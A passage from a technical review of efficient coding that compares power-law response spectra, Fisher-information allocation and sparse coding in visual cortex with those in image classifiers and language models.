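Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) applied the same measure to the brain in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in V1 of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They showed the images twice and counted only the variance shared by the two sets of responses, which excludes noise that differs between them. The variance of the nth component fell approximately as 1/n, with a fitted exponent of 1.04. The result barely changed when they gave all the neurons the same variance, so it reflects correlations between neurons and not just a few very active ones.

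Whitening would have produced a flat spectrum, so V1 is more redundant than a whitened code. Stringer and colleagues suggest that some redundancy is useful because individual neurons often fail to respond. They found that the two strongest components involved neurons throughout the population, so losing any one neuron would matter little. Later components involved fewer neurons and finer details of the images.

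The responses in V1 still followed a power law close to 1/n when the researchers whitened the images before showing them to the mice, so the power law did not come from correlations in the images. That had been a possible explanation because natural images have nearly the same spectrum. The number of different gratings with a spatial frequency below f grows as f², so the kth strongest grating has a frequency proportional to √k. Power falls as 1/f², so the power of the kth grating is proportional to 1/k.

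Stringer and colleagues instead proposed that the exponent keeps the code smooth, meaning that a small change in the image causes only a small change in the response. They proved that a smooth code's variances cannot fall too slowly. A simple model used by Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, helps to explain why. In this model, a population encodes a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line. The nth pair of components responds as cos nθ and sin nθ, with a variance proportional to 1/n^α. Later components oscillate faster, so when θ changes slightly, each pair changes at a rate proportional to n times its amplitude. The squared speed of the whole response is therefore proportional to:

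Σ n² / n^α

With infinitely many components, this sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. Otherwise, the responses trace a curve that is jagged at every scale as the angle changes, and tiny changes in the angle can have disproportionately large effects. For stimuli that vary in d dimensions, the critical exponent is 1 + 2/d. It is 3 for an angle, 1.5 for images that vary in four dimensions, and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in many more. On this account, the mouse's code spreads its variance as widely as it can while remaining smooth. As the theory predicts, the spectrum became steeper when the mice saw sets of images that varied in fewer dimensions.

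Tatsukawa and Teramae dispute that a code has to be smooth to be useful. They calculated how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate the stimulus from noisy responses. Precision stays constant when the exponent is below the critical value, even though the code is not smooth, because the decoder can still rely on the slowly varying components. Above the critical value, precision falls as the spectrum gets steeper. In their theory, the critical exponent is best because a flatter spectrum requires more activity, and therefore more energy, without providing more information. This explanation would not apply to an ordinary artificial network, whose training does not penalize activity.

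Both explanations are for an exponent of about 1, but that estimate may be wrong. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, point out that spectra are hard to estimate from noisy responses, particularly when there are more neurons than trials. They developed new estimators and applied them to mouse V1. A broken power law, with a larger exponent for the later components than for the early ones, fitted better than a single exponent. The later components carry less variance than the original analysis suggested, so the code has substantially fewer effective dimensions. A steeper tail is still compatible with a smooth code, since the theorem only rules out shallow tails, but it removes much of the reason to think that V1's code is right at the limit of smoothness.

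Measurements in other species do not settle the matter. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent close to 1, but in only 166 macaque neurons. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 images and found a power law that extended over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank. The exponent was about 1.6 in their main analysis, but they warn that it depends on the estimator and is not directly comparable to the mouse figure. Each point in their scans also averages over many neurons, so the spectrum may differ from that of individual cells.

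### Spectra of image networks

The mouse result led researchers to ask whether artificial networks would benefit from the same spectrum. They tested this with adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that make a network misclassify it and are often too small for people to notice. If shallow spectra make a code oversensitive, they might make a network easier to fool.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding a penalty to the loss that pushed a layer's spectrum towards 1/n from the tenth component onwards. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty spread the variance over many more dimensions than ordinary training did. It also made the network considerably more robust to adversarial images, although the network had seen none during training. In deeper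 networks, the researchers whitened the middle of three hidden layers, which made its spectrum flat. These networks were fragile, and in the fully connected version, imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not restore robustness.

The whitening result is a reason not to treat low redundancy as a goal in itself. Whitening amplifies weak components until they vary as much as strong ones, just as it amplified the noise in the difference between two pixels. If an attacker can influence the weak components, whitening also amplifies the attack. But the experiments used a very simple task and only three training runs per condition, and the target exponent came from the mouse analysis that Pospisil and Pillow later revised.

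Kong and colleagues measured spectra in two larger networks using about 2,800 photographs. Both were ResNets, a common type of image classifier. The exponents were well below 1 across the layers, so by this measure the networks were less redundant than V1. Versions trained to resist adversarial attacks had slightly steeper spectra, but their exponents were still far below 1. Many units in these networks preferred very fine patterns, but few cells in macaque V1 do. This may explain the shallow spectra, because fine patterns contribute mainly to the later components.

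Nassar and colleagues flattened a steep spectrum and gained robustness, while the robust ResNets had steeper spectra than ordinary ones. In both cases, the more robust networks had exponents closer to 1, which fits the smoothness argument. But the ResNet comparison shows only that robustness and steepness are correlated. Training a network to ignore tiny changes in its input could well reduce its response to fine patterns and steepen the spectrum as a side effect.

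Redundancy also varies within a network. Marshall and Kirchner examined a ResNet trained to reproduce its input images. Its early layers had exponents slightly above 1, the middle layers had exponents below 1, and the final layers had steep spectra again. Training with more dropout generally made the spectra steeper, as one would expect if networks use redundancy to protect information from noise. With 20% dropout, the exponent stayed close to 1. In the later layers of networks with high dropout, however, the spectrum fell in a rough step instead of following a power law, so a single exponent described it poorly.

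Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, likewise found that a single exponent did not fit their networks' spectra. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each on handwritten digits or small greyscale photographs. The spectra followed broken power laws, which the researchers compare with the revised mouse result. Networks trained in the usual way had a shallower tail and were easier to fool than networks trained one layer at a time with a loss that grouped images of the same class. A fit that averages over both parts of the spectrum could hide the difference in the tails.

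### Spectra of language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Like an image classifier, it is not explicitly trained to avoid redundancy. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the spectrum of activations through training in two families of openly released models, OLMo and Pythia, with up to 12 billion weights. They fed each saved version of a model 15,000 passages of text and measured the spectrum at the last token.

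The models' errors fell almost steadily during training, while their redundancy rose, fell and rose again. In a short initial phase, activity collapsed onto a few dominant directions. The entropy rank then grew two- to threefold as variance spread out, and later shrank as variance concentrated along the strongest components. The same sequence appeared in models of different sizes and in both intermediate and final layers. The largest changes in redundancy happened while the training objective stayed the same.

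The phases coincided with different kinds of learning. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. This match levelled off or declined slightly during the later compression, while accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose sharply. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. These are correlations over time, so they do not show that compression caused the improvement on trivia.

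To find a possible cause, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model trained with the same kind of loss. It went through all three phases only if some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models, which predict tens of thousands of tokens, some very common and most rare. The expansion and compression could therefore be by-products of learning to predict words, without training directly favouring more or less redundancy.

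Later training changed the spectrum again. Fine-tuning on example answers or on people's preferences spread the variance out, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers concentrated it. The models trained with reinforcement learning also gave less varied answers. A measurement of redundancy in a language model may therefore not hold after the next stage of training.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, studied what happens when a language model's feed-forward layers get wider. These layers process each token's activations separately and often hold most of the model's weights. They trained models with 70, 130 and 250 million weights from scratch, varying the width of the feed-forward layers from one to eight times the width of the rest of the model, and then calculated both measures of effective dimension.

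The entropy rank grew almost in proportion to width, with fitted exponents between 0.87 and 1.07, while the participation ratio grew much more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. Doubling the width roughly doubled the entropy rank but increased the participation ratio by only a third to a half. The fits for the participation ratio were noisy, especially in the smallest and largest models, but the difference between the two measures was consistent.

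The large increase in entropy rank means that most of the units added by widening a layer were not copies of existing ones. Exact copies, spread evenly over the existing units, would have increased all the variances by the same factor and changed neither measure. The new units mainly added directions with little variance, while the number of directions containing most of the activity grew slowly. Jha and Reagen conclude that feed-forward layers are often wider than necessary, but this doesn't follow from the spectrum alone, because a network's output can depend strongly on a direction with little variance. Their models are also very small compared with current ones.

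### What a power law shows

Power laws in both brains and networks might suggest that the two have arrived at the same efficient code. But a power law can appear in a network that has learned nothing. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, studied a single layer with random weights. The input is Gaussian, with component variances that fall as 1/j^α for some α greater than 1, and each unit applies a polynomial of degree p to a random weighted sum of its inputs. They proved that, for nearly all components, the variance in the layer's activity is proportional to:

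(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

The layer has the same exponent as its input, apart from a factor that changes only slowly with j. For a linear layer, p is 1 and the factor disappears. The proof covers only polynomials, but simulations with other common activation functions, including ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, gave similar spectra.

Paquette and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The photographs had an exponent of 1.35. Every layer of every network, trained or untrained, had a spectrum close to a power law. After training, the exponents in the last layers of three networks were 1.40, 1.46 and 1.53. These spectra were slightly steeper than that of the photographs, whereas whitening would have made them flatter. The changes are small, and in the researchers' simulations the logarithmic factor alone could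 shift the fitted exponent by up to 0.25 in a single layer.

These exponents are all well above those that Kong and colleagues found in ResNets. The two studies used different photographs and networks and fitted different parts of the spectrum (components 11 to 200 in one, and 10 to 999 in the other). If network spectra are often broken power laws, the choice of range could greatly change the fitted exponent. Comparing an exponent from one study with a critical value from another is therefore risky.

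Training can also reshape the spectrum. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) derives an exact solution for a wide two-layer linear network that learns to imitate a fixed target function. The input's variance along component k is proportional to 1/k^α, and the squared strength of the target's dependence on that component is proportional to 1/k^β. Before training, random weights treat all components alike, so the hidden layer's spectrum has the same exponent as the input's, α.

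Early in training, the weights for a component grow at a rate proportional to the input's variance times the strength of the target, which falls as 1/k^(α + β/2). Squaring the weights and multiplying by the input's variance gives the component's variance in the hidden layer, which falls as 1/k^(3α + β). The spectrum therefore becomes much steeper while the network learns its strongest components, then flattens as the weaker ones catch up. The final exponent is α + β if the first layer does most of the learning and α + β/2 if both layers share it. With α and β both equal to 1, the exponent would rise from 1 towards 4 and then settle at 2 or 1.5.

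None of this happens in lazy training, where the weights barely move from their starting values and the exponent stays at α throughout. Even when the weights move a long way, the change affects only a limited range of components, because the target's influence on the weakest ones is too small to outweigh the random starting weights. So different parts of the spectrum can have different exponents, as in a broken power law. Nakamuta and Teramae found similar changes in simulations of nonlinear networks.

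In this theory, a trained network's spectrum is steeper than its input's because the task depends more on some components than on others. Training does not reward the network for transmitting everything about its input, and the spectrum can be steep even if no units are duplicated. To find out whether a network has learned to reduce redundancy, researchers therefore have to compare its spectrum with those of its input and an untrained copy, and consider what the task requires.

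## Why networks become most sensitive to common features

The efficient coding hypothesis also predicts that a code with limited resources should be most sensitive to small differences around the stimulus values that occur most often. In Laughlin's fly cells, for example, the slope of the response curve at each contrast is proportional to how common that contrast is. Image classifiers show a similar pattern for line orientation and colour, although nothing in their training obviously limits their resources.

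### Fisher information

Neuroscientists measure the sensitivity of a whole population with Fisher information. Suppose that a stimulus has a single value s, such as the angle of a line, and that a population gives the noisy response r with probability p(r|s). The Fisher information at s is:

J(s) = −E[∂² log p(r|s) / ∂s²], where E is the average over responses to s

It is large when even a small change in s makes the population respond in a noticeably different way. If neuron i has an average response fᵢ(s) and every neuron has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the formula becomes:

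J(s) = Σ fᵢ′(s)² / σ²

Here, the Fisher information J(s) depends only on the slopes of the response curves. A neuron contributes nothing to it at the neuron's preferred stimulus, because the curve is flat at its peak. The discrimination threshold, the smallest difference an observer can reliably detect, is at least a constant divided by √J(s). Quadrupling the Fisher information therefore halves the lowest possible threshold.

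Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, worked out how a population should distribute its Fisher information. When noise is low, the mutual information between stimulus and response is approximately a constant plus ½∫ p(s) log J(s) ds, where p(s) is the probability of each stimulus value. Some budget has to stop J from being high everywhere. The simplest one fixes the total ∫ √J(s) ds at some value L. Then q(s) = √J(s)/L is positive and integrates to 1, like a probability distribution, and ∫ p log q is largest when q equals p. The best allocation is therefore:

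√J(s) = L p(s)

This budget has a geometric meaning. As s varies, the population's average response traces a curve through the space of possible responses. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) relates the curve's length to the total Fisher information, assuming that noise is the same in every direction and for every stimulus. An efficient code devotes more of this length to common stimuli.

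Ganguli and Simoncelli reached the same result under more biological constraints, a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average number of spikes. In their solution, all neurons have the same peak firing rate, but neurons are more densely packed and more narrowly tuned where stimuli are common. If vertical lines are twice as common as diagonal ones, the population has twice as many neurons per degree around vertical as around diagonal, which gives it four times the Fisher information and half the discrimination threshold there.

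The result depends on noise being low, since otherwise the formula only gives a lower bound on mutual information. This may not be a severe restriction. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) found that the bound was always within 1% of the true value in simulated populations that produced between 0.1 and 10 spikes per neuron.

The choice of goal matters more. If a population minimises the average squared threshold instead of maximising information, Fisher information J should be proportional to √p(s), not p(s)². Stimuli that are twice as common would then have thresholds only 16% lower. Real neurons may fall between the two. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* (Manning, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,007 macaque neurons that respond to small differences between the two eyes' images. It fitted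 the exponent n in J ∝ pⁿ, taking p from the differences people encounter while preparing food. The exponent was 1.5 in V1 and 1.6 in V2, the next visual area, but lower in MT, a later area. The paper interprets this as a shift from preserving information towards supporting discrimination.

### Orientation in human vision

People can detect smaller changes of angle in lines that are nearly vertical or horizontal than in diagonal ones. This is called the oblique effect, and many other animals show it. Photographs of both natural and human-made scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, so efficient coding predicts an effect in this direction.

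Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, measured Fisher information in ten people, who reported the orientation of striped patches while lying in a brain scanner. Their reports varied more for vertical and horizontal stripes than for diagonal ones. But they exaggerated small tilts away from vertical and horizontal, so a small difference between two stimuli became a larger difference between the reports. After the researchers accounted for both effects, Fisher information was highest at vertical and horizontal. Estimates from the scans of early visual cortex varied with orientation in a similar way, and both sets of estimates resembled how common each orientation is in photographs.

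These measurements can't establish that the distribution of orientations causes the effect. Evolution, the anatomy of the eye or the brain's wiring might favour vertical and horizontal for other reasons. Researchers can test for a causal link in networks by training them on photographs tilted by 45 degrees, whereas they can't raise people in a tilted world.

### Orientation and hue in image classifiers

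Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The third, a vision transformer, works largely without convolution. The researchers showed each network a patch of stripes, changed its angle θ slightly and measured how much the activations yᵢ in each layer changed:

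D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

This is the Fisher information the layer would have if every unit had independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The networks have no such noise, so D measures sensitivity, not a limit on what a later layer could detect.

All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal orientations, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. Untrained copies with random weights did not show this effect. It also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so the sizes of the weights alone cannot explain it.

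Benjamin and colleagues then retrained convolutional networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. They did not retrain the transformer because it would have taken too much computation. The retrained networks became more sensitive to diagonal lines and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal ones, but some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal lines remained. The researchers attribute part of the original effect to architecture. Some networks combine the outputs of neighbouring units in overlapping windows on a rectangular grid, which favours the grid's vertical and horizontal directions.

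In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) trained four VGG-16 networks on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on photographs rotated by 45, using a round mask to hide the straight borders. In each case, Fisher information was highest near the orientations that were most common in training. The 22.5-degree result is especially useful for separating the effect of training from that of the pixel grid, because those orientations match neither the grid's sides nor its diagonals. Untrained networks had a weak preference for vertical and horizontal in their later layers, but in the deepest layer it was less than a fifth as strong as in a network trained on upright photographs.

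The networks matched the theory's prediction about which orientations get the most sensitivity, but not its precise formula. Henderson and Serences calculated Fisher information by counting differences between natural images that share an orientation as noise, and they expected it to follow the square of each orientation's frequency. In deep layers of the upright network, it peaked about 5 degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal, with a dip in between. Many units in those layers were narrowly tuned to exactly vertical or horizontal, where their response curves peak and are therefore flat.

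Hue gives a cleaner test because a rectangular grid of pixels should not favour one colour over another. Benjamin and colleagues gave ResNet18 plain coloured images and changed the hue slightly. The network was more sensitive to changes in hues that occur more often in ImageNet. When they trained the network on photographs with hues shifted by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, the pattern of sensitivity shifted too.

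### Learning common features first

The derivation of √J ∝ p assumes a limited coding budget, which is hard to find in these networks. Their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels, the networks have no noise when in use, and deep networks have enough capacity to memorise millions of images of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues propose that the limit comes from learning instead. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method, learn common features sooner than rare ones, and training stops before they have learned the rare ones equally well.

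A network with one linear layer shows how this works. Its task is to reproduce its input, which it can do perfectly by giving every principal component a weight of 1. Consider a component x with variance v and weight w. The network outputs wx, so half the average squared error is ½v(1 − w)². (Halving the error only changes the units of time.) Gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to the slope of this error:

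dw/dt = v(1 − w)

If the weight starts at zero, the solution is:

w(t) = 1 − e^(−vt)

At time 2, a component with variance 1 has reached 86% of its full strength, while one with variance 0.1 has reached only 18%. Benjamin and colleagues define sensitivity as w², so the network is about 23 times as sensitive to the higher-variance component. With enough training, it would represent both equally well.

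For a network with N layers whose weights are already aligned with the principal components, the Methods section of their paper gives:

dw/dt = N v w^(2(N−1)/N) (1 − w)

Here w is the combined weight of all the layers. With N = 1, this is the equation above. The paper describes the rate v as the component's standard deviation, but in its equations v is a variance, because it is an eigenvalue of the input's covariance matrix. The difference is substantial, since the weaker component would have reached 47% at time 2 if the rate were the standard deviation.

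With two layers, growth is also proportional to the weight itself, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A weight of exactly zero would never grow, so the table assumes that the weight starts at 0.01 in the two-layer network.

| Time | One layer, variance 1 | One layer, variance 0.1 | Two layers, variance 1 | Two layers, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 18% | 36% | 1% |
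| 4 | 98% | 33% | 97% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 7% |
| 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Depth makes the order of learning much more pronounced. At time 4, the two-layer network reproduces the strong component almost perfectly and the weak one hardly at all.

The same reasoning can explain the orientation results. Vertical and horizontal patterns have more power in photographs, so the weights for those components grow first. Slightly rotating a nearly vertical line mainly changes these components, so the output changes more than it would for a diagonal line.

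A feature present in a fraction p of images has a variance of p(1 − p), which is close to its frequency p for rare features but falls toward zero for very common ones. A feature present in 99% of images has the same variance as one present in 1%, so the theory predicts that the network learns both equally slowly. This also makes sense under efficient coding, because a feature that is almost always present carries little information.

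In a linear network trained to predict labels, each weight approaches c/v instead of 1, where c is the component's covariance with the label and v is its variance. Variance still affects how quickly the weight approaches its final value, but that value depends on the task. The network doesn't learn a feature that is uncorrelated with the labels, however common the feature is.

To separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 orientation categories. The most common orientation appeared three times as often as the least common. They randomly removed some labels, more often for common orientations, so that the training set as a whole contained the same amount of information about every category. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. When all orientations were equally frequent,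 it became more sensitive to those with more reliable labels.

### How far the explanation goes

On this account, the pattern should fade with enough training, at least in a network that reconstructs its input. Jeon, Choi and Kwon raise this as a limitation in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025), and argue that a lasting efficient code needs a structural constraint. Their network compresses images of stripes into five numbers, and after training √J was highest at the most common orientations. But they also trained the network to match those five numbers to a uniform distribution, much as Laughlin's ideal cell uses all its response levels equally. This objective directly encourages an efficient code, so the result doesn't show that a bottleneck alone is enough.

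It is less clear whether unfinished learning explains the ImageNet results. The mathematics covers linear networks, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify which features a nonlinear network will learn first. Henderson and Serences found that the orientation bias appeared early in training, as this explanation predicts, but an early bias could also arise because it helps with classification. A more direct test would be to train a classifier for much longer and see whether its sensitivity evens out. Noise during training is another possible cause, but dropout can't be the general explanation because only one of the three networks, VGG16, was trained with it.

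Learning strong components first also does not always produce the most efficient code. When there is little noise, the ideal retinal filter amplifies weak components to whiten the signal, whereas a partly trained linear network suppresses them. The two match only when noise is high enough that weak components are not worth amplifying. Benjamin and colleagues compare their network with a code with internal noise, for which they expect greater sensitivity to strong components.

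A different theory predicts that a classifier's sensitivity depends on the boundaries between its categories. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that minimising the usual training loss for classifiers, averaged over all possible inputs, requires maximising the mutual information between the categories and the activity of the last layer before the output. When noise is low, the best code has the most Fisher information where a small change in the input most affects the probability of each category. These places are usually close to category boundaries, where noise would do the most harm. The paper illustrates this with networks trained on artificial data and on handwritten digits.

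Both theories can be right. Few ImageNet categories differ only in the angle of a line or in overall hue, so frequency may affect sensitivity to these properties more than category boundaries do. Boundaries may matter more for properties that distinguish categories, even if few images lie near a boundary. In the experiment with 60 orientation categories, the boundaries were evenly spaced, so their positions alone cannot explain why the network was more sensitive to common orientations.

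### Building a network from principal components

The two-layer example at time 4 comes close to keeping the strongest principal components and discarding the rest. Passi and colleagues built this selection directly into their 11-layer network. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters: eight detect edges at different orientations, and the ninth keeps coarse structure. They then calculated the principal components of the filter outputs over a set of photographs and kept only the strongest, which became the input to the next layer. They built the network one layer at a time, without gradient descent.

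Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. People matched images to the last layer's channels with 87% accuracy, compared with 68% for an untrained network. When the researchers applied the procedure only to the last layer and left the others random, accuracy was 60%, so selecting the strongest components of random features did not help. Participants saw only the 50 of 256 channels with the most variance, and responded faster to those with higher variance. The untested channels may be harder to recognise.

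Passi and colleagues also used each layer's activations to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They focused on higher areas of the visual cortex, which respond to complex features. With only 1,000 training images, one per ImageNet category, the network built from principal components predicted the scans much better than an untrained one. Adding training on labels further improved the predictions from the sixth layer onwards. This hybrid network clearly outperformed one trained only on the same labelled images. With 10,000 images, the network built from principal components alone still beat the untrained one, but the hybrid no longer outperformed the network trained only on labels.

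Giving priority to the strongest components is therefore enough to produce recognisable features and some resemblance to the brain, at least in a network with built-in edge detectors. Good classification and the best predictions of brain activity still required labels.

Two networks can predict brain scans equally well without having learned by the same principle, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training builds features in the same way. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Passi and colleagues fixed up to five early layers and trained the rest to classify images. Accuracy fell only slightly when the fixed layers' weights came from principal components, but much more when the weights were random. A classifier can evidently make good use of early layers that favour high-variance features, though it might have learned different features if those layers had been trained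 too.

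## Sparse coding of natural images

Passi and colleagues built edge detectors into their network. V1 has many similar detectors, called simple cells, which each respond to a bar or edge at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that an algorithm can learn similar detectors from photographs if it has to describe each image with few active elements. This method is called sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders are based on it.

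### Why whitened images still contain edges

Whitening gives gratings of all frequencies equal power, but it need not change their phases, which are the positions of their light and dark stripes. At a sharp edge, gratings of many frequencies line up so that they all turn from dark to light at the same place. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) point out that this alignment does not affect the power spectrum, and so does not affect correlations between pairs of pixels.

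Scrambling the phases of a photograph destroys its edges but leaves its power spectrum intact. In an example from *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes*, most of a local contrast filter's responses to a natural scene are weak, and a few are very strong. Its responses to the scrambled version are more evenly spread.

Olshausen and Field made a similar point with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then generated a new picture with similar statistics, which contained no lines. When they used blocks of 3 × 3 pixels instead, short pieces of line reappeared. Any two dark pixels could lie on a line, so it takes at least a third to tell a line from scattered dots.

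Principal components depend only on pairwise correlations, so they cannot pick out edges. The principal components of natural image patches extend over the whole patch, and Olshausen and Field found that random noise with the same power spectrum gives components that look the same.

Correlations also can't be used to distinguish between different rotations of a whitened signal. Suppose two independent causes, s₁ and s₂, are each zero 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their scaled sum and difference, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, are uncorrelated and have the same variances as the causes, so correlations can't show which pair is the original. But each mixture is nonzero 18.5% of the time instead of 10%, and when one is nonzero, the other is also nonzero 97% of the time. The original causes are sparser and more independent than the mixtures, so an algorithm that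 searches for the sparsest description can recover them.

### The algorithm

The model treats a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors φᵢ, each of which is itself a small patch:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The dictionary is the same for all images, while the coefficients aᵢ change from one image to the next. A good description has a low cost:

E = ½ Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ h(aᵢ)

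The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for the function h and got similar results with all three. Each gives a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when the same power is spread over several. With |a|, for example, coefficients of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while two coefficients of about 0.71 give a penalty of about 1.41.

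Learning alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for each patch by following this equation until the values settle:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − λh′(aᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the dot product of the patch and dictionary vector i, and Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of vectors i and j. A coefficient grows if its vector resembles the patch, but other active vectors that overlap with that vector reduce this growth, and the penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero.

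The algorithm then adjusts the dictionary, with the coefficients fixed:

Δφᵢ = η ⟨(I − Î) aᵢ⟩

Here Î is the reconstruction, η is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over many patches. Each vector moves towards whatever the reconstructions missed when that vector was active. The algorithm also has to control the vectors' lengths, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by making every vector longer and every coefficient smaller, without making the code sparser.

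### An example in the plane

If a patch has only two pixels, every image is a point in a plane. The image (0.5, 0.866), for example, lies at a distance of 1 from the origin. With the perpendicular dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), its only exact description has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.866, whose absolute values sum to 1.37.

Now add a vector that points in the direction of the image, (0.5, 0.866). The dictionary is overcomplete, since it has three vectors for two dimensions, and the image has infinitely many exact descriptions. Three of them are:

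| Coefficient of (1, 0) | Coefficient of (0, 1) | Coefficient of (0.5, 0.866) | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients selects the last description, which uses only the new vector, whereas penalizing their squares would select the middle one, which uses all three vectors.

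The full cost also allows some reconstruction error. With the absolute-value penalty and λ = 0.1, the new vector's coefficient is 0.9 and the other two stay at zero. The vector (0, 1) on its own matches the image quite well, with b = 0.866, but its overlap with the new vector subtracts 0.866 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78. This leaves about 0.09, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, so its coefficient stays at zero.

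A linear filter would have responded to the image with 0.866, regardless of the other filters' responses. Olshausen and Field suggest in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) that such competition could explain why simple cells are not perfectly linear.

### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained the model on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Before training, they filtered out the finest detail. They also whitened the photographs, because the reconstruction error would otherwise have depended mostly on coarse structure. The 192 dictionary vectors started as random noise and settled after about 400,000 patches.

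The vast majority of the learned vectors were localised (confined to part of the patch), oriented (striped at a particular angle) and bandpass (limited to a range of spatial frequencies). Together they covered the full range of positions, angles and scales. The code also became sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high when many values are near zero and a few are extreme, rose from 7 to 20. Their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The reconstruction error was 10% of the images' variance.

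The localised edge detectors reflect the structure of the photographs, since the algorithm learned other features from other images. When Olshausen and Field gave it artificial images made from a few random pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they made the images from a few gratings, it learned gratings that filled the patch.

The learned vectors resemble simple cells closely but not exactly. They covered an average of 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as wide, while simple cells are about twice as long as wide. The model also left out several properties of V1, including some simple cells' preference for movement in one direction and the behavior of complex cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle even if its exact position changes.

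### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar results by optimizing directly for statistical independence. They also treated an image x as a weighted sum, x = As, where the columns of the matrix A are the dictionary vectors and s lists the underlying causes. They used independent component analysis (ICA) to look for a matrix of filters W whose outputs, u = Wx, are statistically independent. If the causes are independent and the method succeeds, W is the inverse of A and u equals s, apart from the order and scale of the causes.

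Many matrices decorrelate the outputs, including those made of principal components or centre-surround filters like the retina's. To get closer to independence, Bell and Sejnowski passed each output through an S-shaped curve and maximised the joint entropy of the resulting values. Joint entropy is high when each output uses its whole range evenly, as Laughlin's fly cell does, and no output duplicates information in the others.

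They trained the filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four natural scenes. Most of the 144 filters became localised and oriented, and their outputs were sparser than those of the other decorrelating filters. Although sparseness was not the stated goal, the S-shaped curve they used works best when the causes have sparse distributions, so the two methods are more similar than their goals suggest.

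ICA and sparse coding differ mainly in how they represent an image. ICA with as many filters as pixels computes its outputs with a single matrix multiplication and can rebuild the image perfectly. Sparse coding can use an overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than the image has pixels, but it has to compute the coefficients through competition among those elements, and it rebuilds the image with some error.

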